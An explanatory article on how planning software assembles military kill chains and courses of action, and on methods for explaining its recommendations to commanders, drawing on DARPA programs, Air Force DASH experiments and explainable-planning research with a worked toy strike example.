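# Explaining automatically composed plans and kill chains to commanders

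## What is a kill chain, and how does software put one together?

Military planning means deciding which units will do what, where and when to carry out a mission. Officers have long done this with maps, reference tables and discussion. Armed forces are now testing software that assembles candidate plans, ranks them and shows one or a few to an officer, who must accept, change or reject them. Explaining such a plan means telling the officer why the software arrived at it, in a way that helps the officer judge whether it is good.

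Many of these plans are kill chains. A kill chain is the series of linked steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, with the sensor, weapon and support unit assigned to each. The US Air Force counts six steps, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Crews detect a possible target, establish its position, follow it as it moves, choose a weapon and get approval to use it, strike, and look at the damage. The chain can be short. In an example from *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), a drone or ground robot spots an enemy tank and passes the coordinates to a launcher in the rear, which fires.

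A kill web is a pool of sensors, weapons and support units from which a commander can assemble many kill chains, so losing one sensor does not end the attack. CNA (2026), a US defense research organization, adds the term "kill mesh" for a collection so diverse that algorithms have to work out the kill chains, and warns that those chains may be less predictable. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also calls such a collection a "kill web".

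Much of the interest in such pools goes back to mosaic warfare, a concept that DARPA promoted in the late 2010s. Under this concept, commanders would combine many simpler, cheaper and partly expendable platforms, like tiles, into the force a mission needs, instead of relying on a few elaborate systems that each fit only one place in a force.

A commander holds lawful authority over subordinates by rank or assignment, according to *FM 1-02.1*, the U.S. Army's manual of military terms. The commander sets the "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. The staff help the commander plan and control the operation. Air battle managers are the Air Force specialists who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an airpower think tank, wants them to have the tools and authority to construct kill chains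 in real time, but they cannot order a space or cyber operation and have to put together the options for a general who can.

Staff present the commander with courses of action (COAs), candidate plans that each state who does what, where and when. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four parts, in which staff analyze the mission, develop several COAs, test them by wargaming, and bring them to a decision. When people do all of this, someone usually remembers why an option was dropped, which is less likely when software does part of the work.

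### From many candidates to a few

A planner is software that builds a plan. It needs a planning model, which describes the available units, what each action needs and does, the constraints, and the goals. It also needs an objective, which is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, such as the probability of success or the time taken. Most planners then generate candidate plans, discard or penalize those that break a constraint (too little fuel, a closed airfield, a forbidden target), score the rest against the objective, and shorten the list so a person can read it. Some repeat this cycle thousands of times, using the scores from one round to choose the candidates for the next. A language model can also write a plan directly, without this kind of explicit search.

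Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a simple example of this assembly, an Air Force experiment in May 2026. One program recommended actions a crew could take against a target, and a second ranked the weapons best suited to each action. A third turned each pairing of action and weapon into a course of action (COA) by adding the support it would need while under way. The number of possible COAs grows at this last step, because a bomber may have several approach routes, and each may need its own tankers, surveillance and suppression of air defenses.

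### Composition by bidding

DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs program (ACK) borrowed its method from online commerce. DARPA's *ACK* page lists three obstacles: commanders can see little of what other services have available, the services have different missions and so no shared measure of the burden of helping one another, and someone has to compare the resulting options quickly.

The program uses a market in which commanders who need an effect on a target are the consumers, and units from any service that could supply a sensor, a weapon or support are the suppliers. A software layer called a "Virtual Liaison" connects the organizations to a "Capability Marketplace", where consumers and suppliers exchange bids and offers. Tim Grayson, then head of the responsible DARPA office, told a conference that an available asset "raises its hand" and the commander can take it, C4ISRNET reported.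 Grayson spoke of finding a "good enough" capability, and left to a separate program the question of how an aircraft would get to the target through crowded airspace.

DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes a live air defense demonstration in which the software analyzed thousands of options against incoming cruise missiles. It then recommended a set of assets and one "play" to the mission commander. A play is a ready-made pattern of command and control. After the commander selected the play, the software sent it to the systems that scrambled the fighters.

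The market also lets suppliers offer an effect without revealing how they would achieve it, which makes it easier for organizations with sensitive capabilities to take part. But a commander who asks why the software preferred one supplier to another may not get a full answer, because some of the reasons may be known only to an organization that joined on the condition that it would not have to reveal them.

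### Composition by search

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how a planner from the Swedish Defence Research Agency works. In its scenario, an enemy ("red") force of 16 platoons advances across Rådmansö, a coastal area in central Sweden, through 14 areas that the planner treats as boxes. The defender ("blue") has up to 16 platoons and must decide which box each should occupy. With 16 distinct platoons there are 14^16 possible placements, about two billion billion, so the planner has to sample them.

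The planner starts with 256 placements, which a statistical design spreads evenly over the possibilities, and simulates the battle that follows from each. It then makes new placements from old ones in two ways. Four times in ten, it picks a placement from the pool, favoring better ones, and moves a single platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. Six times in ten, it uses a genetic algorithm, which usually takes two good placements and copies each platoon's position from one or the other with equal chance. The planner simulates each new placement and adds it to the pool, then drops the worst one. It stops when the best 40 placements have gone 17 rounds in a row without a new entry.

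Inside the simulation, platoons drive to their boxes at 30 km/h. Where the two sides meet, loss tables from the US Army school at Fort Leavenworth determine how much "combat value" each side loses, on a scale where a full-strength armored battalion counts as 1.0. A force that falls to 30 percent of its original value is out. A blue platoon that runs into the enemy before reaching its box has made an illegal move, and the placement takes a heavy penalty. The final score, which the planner tries to make as low as possible, reduces to

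score = 1.1 × (red combat value remaining) − 0.2 × (blue combat value remaining)

and a score below zero means that blue has stopped the advance.

Together, the two weights make surviving enemy strength count five and a half times as much as the same amount of surviving friendly strength. That fits the priorities Schubert and colleagues chose, which were to prevent a breakthrough first and limit friendly losses second. A commander ordered to keep the battalion intact for next week would want different weights, and the finished map would not show that the weights had determined the plan.

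With ten platoons, the planner evaluated about 4,500 placements and took 456 seconds on average, using twelve processor cores. Seven platoons were the fewest that could stop the red force. In the best seven-platoon plan, one platoon fights a delaying action in a forward box while five wait in another box for the decisive battle.

Thousands of scored placements are of little use to a commander, and the best of them tend to look alike. The planner therefore groups placements that are similar in layout and score, and displays the best member of each of the top ten groups. Schubert and colleagues argue against showing only the best plan because a person who sees one plan can only accept or reject it, cannot apply much expertise, and may eventually ignore the system. The short list has to offer a real choice, but in the seven-platoon case it hardly did, since only two of the 51 groups contained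 any placement that won.

The demonstration is a simplified computer simulation. It ignores terrain and weather, and the red platoons keep to their routes whatever blue does. Schubert and colleagues leave open the question of how the system and its user would interact.

### The Air Force experiments of 2025

Officers did use such software in a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military coding team worked beside the battle managers who would use the tools, building them within about two weeks in an unclassified facility in Las Vegas. Each experiment addressed one of the 52 decisions into which the Air Force divides command and control. The participants were working battle managers and other operators, so the results are about the people who prepare options, and only indirectly about the commanders who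 choose among them.

The Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, in April 2025, tested tools that help battle managers decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools cut average decision time seven-fold, with errors level with those of unaided battle managers. The battle managers always worked through one scenario unaided before using the tools on a similar one, so practice may account for some of the gain.

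DASH-2, held that July, focused on matching weapons to targets. This is slow work because one strike may need two aircraft with different weapons, an intelligence aircraft and a data link at the same time. According to Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the series, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Henley said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour (*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). That is about 300 options per problem, with three minutes to review them.

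Henley said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. General Claude was less positive, saying the courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. Both accounts can be true, because software can err as often as people do but in ways that are harder to see. Even at equal error rates, thirty times as many options means thirty times as many bad ones.

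The infrared case is an example of a flawed plan, meaning a plan that cannot work, or is clearly worse than an available alternative, in the real situation and not only in the planning model. The weapon was available and suited the target, but the software did not account for how cloud affects infrared sensors, so a reader of the finished COA would have had to do so. Some of the tools displayed reasons for their rankings, and in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one airman said this gave battle managers more confidence. Neither DefenseScoop nor Henley reports whether the reasons helped anyone spot a bad match.

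In DASH-3, held in the autumn, US, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action (COAs) for problems ranging from long-range kill chains to moving aircraft between bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their COAs were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's COAs met that standard.

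Col. John Ohlund, who led the series, qualified that comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, giving them problems that spanned several services and one hour to solve them under pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations, and one junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. Because of secrecy rules, they used unclassified approximations instead of the networks and performance data they knew. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and they forgot or misremembered some of the material. The winning company had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could process. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and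 that generating COAs is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for the human operators as a group. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the other tools scored, or how many COAs the evaluators judged. The organizers did not fully build weather into the simulation; people added it by hand, as an airfield closure or a delay. So the high score may be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake General Claude described in the COAs from DASH-2. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting place. The series continued in 2026, but Henley's account of a later sprint, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no comparable figure.

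Even with those discounts, the gain in speed is large, and it changes what is left for people to do. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps build the decision, from a human on the loop, who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has done the recommending, triaging and sequencing. The human on the loop gets a set of options from which software has already dropped those that scored a little lower, those that broke a constraint the commander might have been willing to lift, and perhaps the plan the commander would have drawn up. The commander has to judge a finished plan without the alternatives that would show whether it is a good one.

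## Why is a plan harder to explain than a single classification?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tank", with a score. Many methods of explaining the label point to the parts of the picture that most affected it. LIME, a widely used method, hides patches of the picture, records how the score changes, and highlights the patches that made the most difference. An analyst has some reason to trust the label if the highlight is on the turret, and a reason to doubt it if the highlight is on the mud behind the vehicle.

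Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers developed the explanation methods LIME and SHAP for classifiers, and that others later applied them to software that learns to act by trial and error. Such software chooses each action to increase the total reward over a whole sequence, so the reason for an action may lie in what it makes possible later. Most explanation methods still address single decisions, and according to *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) they often fail on decisions that take several steps of reasoning.

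### An example with four possible plans

In an invented example, a target will leave its position in 40 minutes. Two sensors could track it. An optical drone takes 10 minutes and gets a track with probability 0.9, and a radar satellite takes 25 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.8. Two weapons could strike it. An aircraft takes 20 minutes and hits with probability 0.8, but it needs a jammer to blind the enemy's radars. The jammer takes 15 minutes to arrive and can travel while the sensor is working. A missile fired from a ship takes 12 minutes, hits with probability 0.7 and needs no jammer. The weapon starts once the sensor has finished and the jammer, if the plan includes one, has arrived.

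The planner's objective is the probability of success, which is the chance of a track multiplied by the chance of a hit.

| Plan | Minutes | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, jammer and aircraft | 15 + 20 = 35 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Drone and missile | 10 + 12 = 22 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Satellite and missile | 25 + 12 = 37 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Satellite, jammer and aircraft | 25 + 20 = 45 | too late |

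The planner recommends the drone, the jammer and the aircraft. A method like LIME could correctly identify the jammer's arrival time and the aircraft's hit probability as influences on this result, but it would leave out most of what a commander needs to judge the plan.

The reason for one step in a plan can lie in another step. A jammer neither finds the target nor hits it, but it is in the plan because the aircraft cannot go in without it. Those two steps are next to each other, but in a long plan, related steps can be hours apart. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the load during the evening peak would be too heavy for the network to change its configuration.

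The choice also depends on what else needs the same units. Suppose a second target appears outside the ship's range, and there is a drone for each target but only one jammer. The planner may send the jammer and aircraft to the second target and leave the first to the missile, which lowers the chance of success against the first from 0.72 to 0.63. An officer who looks only at the first target will think the planner has made a mistake. Weapons also affect one another's value. One missile with a 0.7 chance of hitting adds 0.7 to the chance of destroying a target, but a second one fired at the same target adds only 0.21, because it matters only if the first misses. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, point out that existing methods of assigning weapons by distributed bidding typically ignore this dependence.

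Finally, calling a plan the best implies that no alternative is better. A classifier scores every label in a fixed list, so anyone can look up the runner-up. A planner cannot score every possible plan for a problem of realistic size. With 5 sensors, 4 jammers and 6 weapons, there are 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 possible kill chains for one target. For ten targets there are 120^10 combinations, or about 6 × 10^20, if there are no limits on sharing sensors, jammers and weapons between targets. Scoring them all at a billion combinations a second would take nearly 20,000 years.

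The limits on sharing reduce that number but make the problem harder. Without them, the planner could score the 120 chains for each of the ten targets separately and pick the best one for each. But a jammer used on one target is unavailable for another, so the planner has to consider all ten together. Matching weapons to targets is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every case. Mammadov and colleagues write that exact methods can guarantee the best assignment only for small or simplified problems.

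### What an explanation may have to show

Telling a commander that a plan is the best one implies that it works, that each step is necessary, that no better plan exists, and that the planning model is right. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

Checking that a plan works is routine. The planning model lists each action's preconditions (what it needs before it can start) and its effects (what it changes). A checking program begins with the starting situation and goes through the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. In the example, the track exists at minute 10 and the jammer is in place at minute 15, so the aircraft can start at minute 15 and strike at minute 35, five minutes before the target leaves. The checker can be separate from the planner, which guards against errors in the planner's own code. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof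 Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) cites existing tools that do this. A plan that passes the check can still fail, and the recommended one is expected to miss 28 times in 100.

Software can show why a step is necessary by tracing causal links, which record that one step brings about a condition a later step requires. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) turned this into a small set of logical rules in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*. A step is necessary if it achieves one of the goals or establishes a precondition of another necessary step. Similar rules cover steps that come from breaking a larger task into parts. An explanation is then a proof that leads from the step to the goal. For example, the jammer is necessary because it blinds the radars, the aircraft needs the radars blind to hit the target, and hitting the target is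 the goal.

"Necessary" here means only that the plan fails if the step is removed. Seegebarth and colleagues note that a different plan might not need that step. The drone and missile plan, for example, has no jammer. A commander who reads that the jammer is necessary could easily conclude that every attack needs one.

Deciding which chain to show is also hard. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their software on a plan with 47 steps, counting the broader tasks that the planner had broken down into basic actions. With two seconds for each step, it found from 1 to 8,147 explanations per step, and 961 on average. All of them were correct, and the software had no good way to choose among them.

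Causal links describe only the plan in hand, so they cannot show that no better plan exists. For that, a planner needs a bound, a limit that no plan can beat. Planners often get one by dropping an awkward constraint and solving the easier problem that remains, because its best score must be at least as good as the best score in the real problem. In the example, without the timing constraint, the planner could combine the best sensor, which has a 0.9 chance, with the best weapon, which has a 0.8 chance, so no plan can do better than 0.72. The recommended plan reaches 0.72, so the planner can prove it is the best without checking the other three.

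It is rarely that easy. Suppose the jammer took 25 minutes to arrive. Both aircraft plans would then take 45 minutes and miss the deadline, and the best remaining plan would be the drone and missile at 0.63. The bound computed without the deadline would still be 0.72, so the planner could guarantee only that its plan is at most 0.09 short of the best possible. To close the gap, it has to rule out the aircraft, which lowers the bound to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the same as the plan. Branch and bound, a standard search method, repeats this on a large scale. It splits the possible plans into groups, computes a bound for each, and discards any group whose bound is no better than the best plan found so far.

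Proving that a plan is the best often takes far longer than finding it. In simulated assignments of tasks to teams of vehicles, *A Decomposition Approach to Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control* reports that the search found the best assignment after 8 branches on average, but needed 740 to prove it was the best. *On Multi-Step Sensor Scheduling via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that proving a sensor schedule is the best can require evaluating most of the inferior ones. A planner with little time can stop early and report how far its plan could be from the best. For radar search patterns, according to *Branch-and-Bound Method for Just-in-Time Optimization of Radar Search Patterns* (2020), the method typically gets within 10 percent of the best possible score very quickly when it has many patterns to choose from. Telling a commander that a plan is at most 10 percent short of the best is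 useful, and much more precise than calling it "recommended". Many planners cannot give such a bound. The Swedish planner described earlier stops when its list of the best placements has settled, which gives no bound on the placements it never tried.

When a planner does prove that its plan is the best, others can check the proof. Dold and colleagues modified a standard search algorithm so that it also writes out a certificate, which takes modestly more computation. The certificate describes a set that includes every situation the available actions could bring about at each cost, and shows that no situation in the set achieves the goal at a lower cost than the plan. A commander would never read the certificate, but a small independent program can check it.

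All of these checks take their facts from the planning model, so none can show that the model is right. Suppose low cloud cuts the drone's chance of a track from 0.9 to 0.4, and the planning model has no entry for cloud. The recommended plan's true probability of success is then 0.32, much worse than the 0.56 for the satellite and missile. The precondition check still passes, the causal links still hold, and the planner can still prove that no plan beats 0.72. The infrared weapon in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment could have passed the same checks if the software's planning model contained nothing about cloud. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that such models are often approximate and that users will not always be satisfied with the resulting plans.

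Evidence about the model has to come from elsewhere, such as a weather report, test records for the weapon, or an officer who has flown in that valley. Planning does have one advantage over neural networks. Fox and colleagues point out that a planning model usually describes what can be done, not how the planner should search, so a person who knows the domain can read it without understanding the algorithm. An officer who sees "drone gets a track: 0.9" can object to the number, but would have no basis for objecting to a weight inside a neural network.

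### Six questions about a plan

Fox and colleagues also list six questions that people ask about plans. Here they are with an instance of each from the example.

1. Why is this action in the plan? ("Why the jammer?") In a long plan, naming the later step that depends on it may be enough. In a short one the questioner can already see that, and usually has an alternative in mind.
2. Why not the action I would have chosen? ("Why not the ship's missile?") An answer has to show that the alternative fails, or that it does no better.
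3. Why is this plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? ("How is the aircraft better, if the missile gets there 13 minutes sooner?") The questioner has now named a measure, and it may differ from the planner's. The missile plan is the faster one; the planner was maximizing probability.
4. Why is that impossible? ("Why can't the aircraft work with the satellite?") One late plan is easy to explain. When no plan exists at all, the software has to rule out every possibility and then condense that into a short argument, which Fox and colleagues call extremely challenging.
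5. Why do we have to replan now? If the drone is 12 minutes late, the track comes at minute 22 and the aircraft strikes at minute 42, after the target has gone.
6. Why don't we have to replan? If the drone is only 4 minutes late, the track comes at minute 14. The aircraft was waiting for the jammer until minute 15 anyway, so nothing changes.

The last two come up while crews carry out the plan, and software can prepare for them by keeping a list of the facts that the remaining steps depend on. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that detected, during an inspection, that there was no route between two of its waypoints. The system could name the later leg that had become impossible and the fact that had changed.

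"Why this plan?" is a broad question. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats it as "why this plan, as opposed to all others?", and answering that requires a bound on how good any other plan could be. If the commander names one alternative, the question is much easier to answer, because the software can work out that plan and compare the two.

For most of these questions, a commander learns little from the answer that the chosen action had a better heuristic score. A heuristic is a quick estimate, often of the remaining distance to the goal, that many planners use to decide which action to try next. Magazzeni, who co-wrote the list of questions, calls this answer "quick (and useless)" in the slides for *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*. It may well be a faithful explanation, since the score did determine the choice.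 But the estimate usually comes from a simplified version of the problem, in units that mean nothing to a commander, and the planner makes it before working out how the alternative would turn out. Telling a commander that the drone scored 3 and the satellite 5 shows only that the planner chose the drone, which was already clear from the plan.

The score does help the people who build planners. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) separates explanations of the algorithm, which are mainly useful to its designers, from explanations in terms of the planning model, which make up most of the research. Model-based explanations work for any planning method, because anyone can check a plan's times, preconditions and probabilities without knowing how the planner found it.

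### Shortening a long plan

A plan for ten targets might involve dozens of units and hundreds of actions. A commander cannot read a reason for each of them, so a person or a program has to leave some of the reasons out.

An explanation can group actions. Seegebarth and colleagues let an explanation refer to a broad task, such as "obtain a picture", in place of the several button presses that make it up. The explanation still shows the conditions the task needs from the rest of the plan, but omits those its own steps supply to one another. Similarly, "suppress the air defenses" could stand for a dozen actions in a strike plan. A commander would then see that the strike depends on the suppression, but might not see that the suppression depends on a single jammer.

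Another way is to merge repetitive steps. PlanVerb, a program by Canal, Krivić and colleagues (2022), turns a robot's moves from A to B, B to C and C to D into one move from A to D, and joins actions to their purposes with phrases like "so that" and "which will allow". In an online survey, 42 people, most of whom had never worked with planning software, read two descriptions of a plan for office robots and answered multiple-choice questions about why particular actions were in it. More than 80 percent answered correctly with the shortened description that included reasons, compared with about half with the step-by-step description that left them out. However, the descriptions also differed in length, and the reasons nearly stated the answers. The survey shows that people can find a step's purpose in such text, but it included no question about whether the plan was good.

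People shorten plans differently when they do the explaining themselves. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, presented at the ICAPS planning conference in 2026, Krarup, Coles and colleagues recruited 20 people online, among them engineers, a carer and a therapist. Each worked through four puzzles about delivering packages, pointing a satellite, building houses and driving a rover. They saw the best plan, then learned that an added restriction had made the plan worse or the task impossible, and had to explain why. They gave 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words.

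The researchers wanted to know whether people explain by abstraction, which here means removing a detail from the problem so that it allows more plans. If removing a detail makes the difference between two plans disappear, that detail caused the difference. For example, if a second truck takes longer because it is too heavy for a bridge, removing the bridge's weight limit would make both trucks do equally well. In the 40-minute example, if no jammer is available and the best plan drops from 0.72 to 0.63, removing the rule that the aircraft needs a jammer would make 0.72 possible again. So the short explanation is that the aircraft can't go in without a jammer. "The missile hits less often" is also true, but it describes the difference without giving its cause.

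Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94 percent) matched some abstraction of the problem, and 123 gave a cause while 37 only described what had changed. The 94 percent may somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because the researchers themselves worked out which detail each explanation implied, and almost any explanation that mentioned a rule of the puzzle would count as a match. People also cited more detail than the researchers had expected. Only 71 of the 151 relied on a single abstraction, and the rest combined two to five.

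Participants also got causes wrong. Of the 265 abstractions the researchers extracted, 159 removed the difference between the plans completely, 58 removed part of it, and 48 had no effect on it. Many of the 48 came from one satellite puzzle, where people blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do that while doing other things, so it added no time to the plan. The same mistake would be easy to make with the drone, whose 10 minutes run alongside the jammer's 15 and add nothing to the plan's 35. The puzzles were small, with every rule written down, and the study mentions no deadline pressure. A staff officer summarizing a plan for a commander could make the same kind of mistake in a summary that sounds reasonable.

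## How can software answer "why this plan and not that one"?

A commander who asks "why the drone?" may want to know why the planner chose the drone rather than the satellite, why it is sending one drone rather than two, or why it needs a new track at all. Each of these questions needs a different answer. The alternative the commander has in mind is called the foil, and an answer that cites the differences between the plan and the foil is called a contrastive explanation.

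The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated the problem in the early 1980s with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) draws on an earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps the most important finding, in Miller's view, was that people who ask "why P?" mean "why P rather than Q?", often without stating Q. They tend to ask when something surprises them, and Q is what they expected to happen. An explainer who knows Q therefore has a good idea of what the questioner has missed.

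Knowing Q also shortens the answer. In an example from the 1980s, a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but other barns have those and don't burn, so anyone comparing this barn with others will give only the cigarette as the cause.

Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, made this precise in 1990 with his difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Suppose the commander in the 40-minute example asks why the planner chose the drone rather than the satellite. The drone gets its track at minute 10, early enough for the aircraft to strike before the target leaves. The satellite gets its track at minute 25, leaving only 15 minutes, and the aircraft needs 20. The aircraft's need for a jammer also shaped the plan, but it is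 the same with either sensor, so the answer can leave it out.

Temple argued in 1988 that "rather than" questions are not special, and that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about why "P and not Q" is true. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would take a full explanation of P and another of why Q did not happen. For the barn, that would include the oxygen and why other barns don't usually catch fire. For a plan, it would include most of the planning model. Lipton's reply seems right for commanders, who have little use for a complete explanation.

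David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if Q had occurred. This takes guesswork for historical events, but a planner can work it out by making a second plan in which Q occurs.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a system that answers questions this way in five stages.

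1. The user asks a question about the plan, such as "why not the satellite?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the plan must use the satellite in place of the drone.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning model.
4. The planner that made the original plan solves this restricted problem.
5. The software shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.

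The user can then accept either plan or ask another question. A new question can add to the earlier constraints or start again from the original model.

If Π is the planning model and φ is the constraint that expresses the user's suggestion, every plan for the restricted model Π × φ is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. The constraint can remove plans but never add any, so the best plan for Π × φ cannot be better than the best plan for Π. The gap between them is how much worse the user's suggestion makes the best plan. A separate program also checks the plan for Π × φ against the original model, in case the software made a mistake when it added the constraint.

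In the example, replacing the drone with the satellite leaves two of the four plans. One uses the jammer and the aircraft and takes 45 minutes, five minutes too long. The other uses the missile, and its probability of success is 0.56, down from 0.72. If the aircraft could still arrive in time, the probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so half of the loss comes from the satellite's lower chance of getting a track and half from having to use the missile.

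Other questions about the same plan work in the same way:

| Question | Constraint | Best remaining plan | Minutes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the jammer? | No jammer | Drone and missile | 22 | 0.63 |
| Why not strike sooner? | Strike by minute 30 | Drone and missile | 22 | 0.63 |
| Why not the satellite? | Satellite, no drone | Satellite and missile | 37 | 0.56 |
| Why not the satellite with the aircraft? | Satellite and aircraft, no drone | None | – | – |

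A commander who asks "Why the jammer?" now learns that doing without it would lower the probability by 0.09 and save 13 minutes, and may decide that the jammer would be better used elsewhere. This answer is more useful than the one from causal links, which showed only that the aircraft needs the jammer.

A commander might also ask, "Why did you choose the aircraft today when you chose the missile yesterday?" Miller calls such questions bi-factual, because both events happened, and in 2021 knew of no work that answered them. The software would have to compare the two days' planning models, rather than restrict today's problem, and find, for example, that the jammer was 25 minutes away yesterday and is 15 minutes away today.

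### What people asked

To find out which constraints the system would need, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people online, aged 21 to 39, none of whom worked in planning. The participants watched three short animations of plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the researchers sorted 151 of them into seven types.

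| Question | Number | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | The action must not occur |
| Why this action here, and not that one? | 35 | The other action takes its place |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | The action must occur |
| Why is this action before (or after) that one? | 10 | The order is reversed |
| Why does this action happen outside this period? | 6 | It may occur only in the period |
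| Why does it happen at this time? | 6 | It must occur earlier, or later, by a set amount |
| Why does it not happen in this period? | 2 | It must occur in the period, and may also occur at other times |

The researchers concluded that 90 percent of the questions were contrastive, but that figure depends on how they sorted them. They treated a plain "why did it do that?" as "why did it do that, rather than not do it?", so they supplied the foil themselves. Participants named a particular action they would have preferred in only 35 questions. For two of the three animations, the researchers also told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, although nearly all the questions about the other animation also began with "why".

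The participants could also see the whole situation. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing software that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Over 70 percent of their questions were "what" questions, mostly asked to uncover hidden information about the state of the game. Like those people, a commander sees only part of the situation, and may have many such questions before asking "why".

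The software writes the constraints into the planning model as extra facts. To force an action, it adds the fact "this action has happened", which is false at the start and becomes true only when the action occurs, and makes that fact one of the goals. To forbid an action, it adds "this action has not happened", which must still be true at the end. To control timing, it adds a fact that is true only between, say, minutes 10 and 20, and makes it a precondition of the action. The result is still an ordinary planning model, so the method works with many planners without changing them.

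### When the planner takes the question too literally

A planner can satisfy a constraint and still not answer the question the user meant to ask. In an example from Krarup and colleagues' paper, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets, and one of them has to set up each shelf before a pallet can go on it. Suppose the user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. The planner sends Tom to set up shelf 4, then carries on with the original plan. The new plan takes 23 units of time instead of 20, and the work on shelf 4 contributes nothing.

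The researchers then tried a stricter constraint, which required the action to be part of a chain of causes that ends in a goal. The planner satisfied it by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again on the way to its real destination. The new plan took 29 units. Ruling out every such detour would take a much longer search.

The same thing could happen with "why not the satellite?" If the constraint only requires the plan to use the satellite, and the planning model allows two sensors to observe one target, the planner can add a satellite pass that no other step depends on. The plan still relies on the drone and still scores 0.72, so the commander might conclude that using the satellite wouldn't lower the score. The constraint must also exclude the drone, even though the commander never mentioned it.

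Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, show that the alternative plan a user gets depends on the point from which the planner replans. In their example, two trucks deliver two packages, and the user, who would like to keep one truck in reserve, asks why the second package does not go into the first truck. When the planner starts from the beginning with that loading step as a requirement, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. When it keeps the plan up to that step and replans the rest, one truck delivers both packages, as the user wanted. But the steps it keeps may no longer make sense. In a variant of the problem, the second driver still walks a long way to the trucks, and everything waits for the second driver to arrive, although the first driver could now make both deliveries alone.

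In the 40-minute example, a commander might ask why the aircraft goes in at minute 15 rather than the missile. If the software keeps everything up to minute 15 and then switches to the missile, the missile hits at minute 27 and the jammer has made an unnecessary trip. If the software replans from the start using the missile, it hits at minute 22 and the jammer is never sent. Replanning from the start is a fairer test of the missile option, but if the jammer has already left, the first comparison is the right one.

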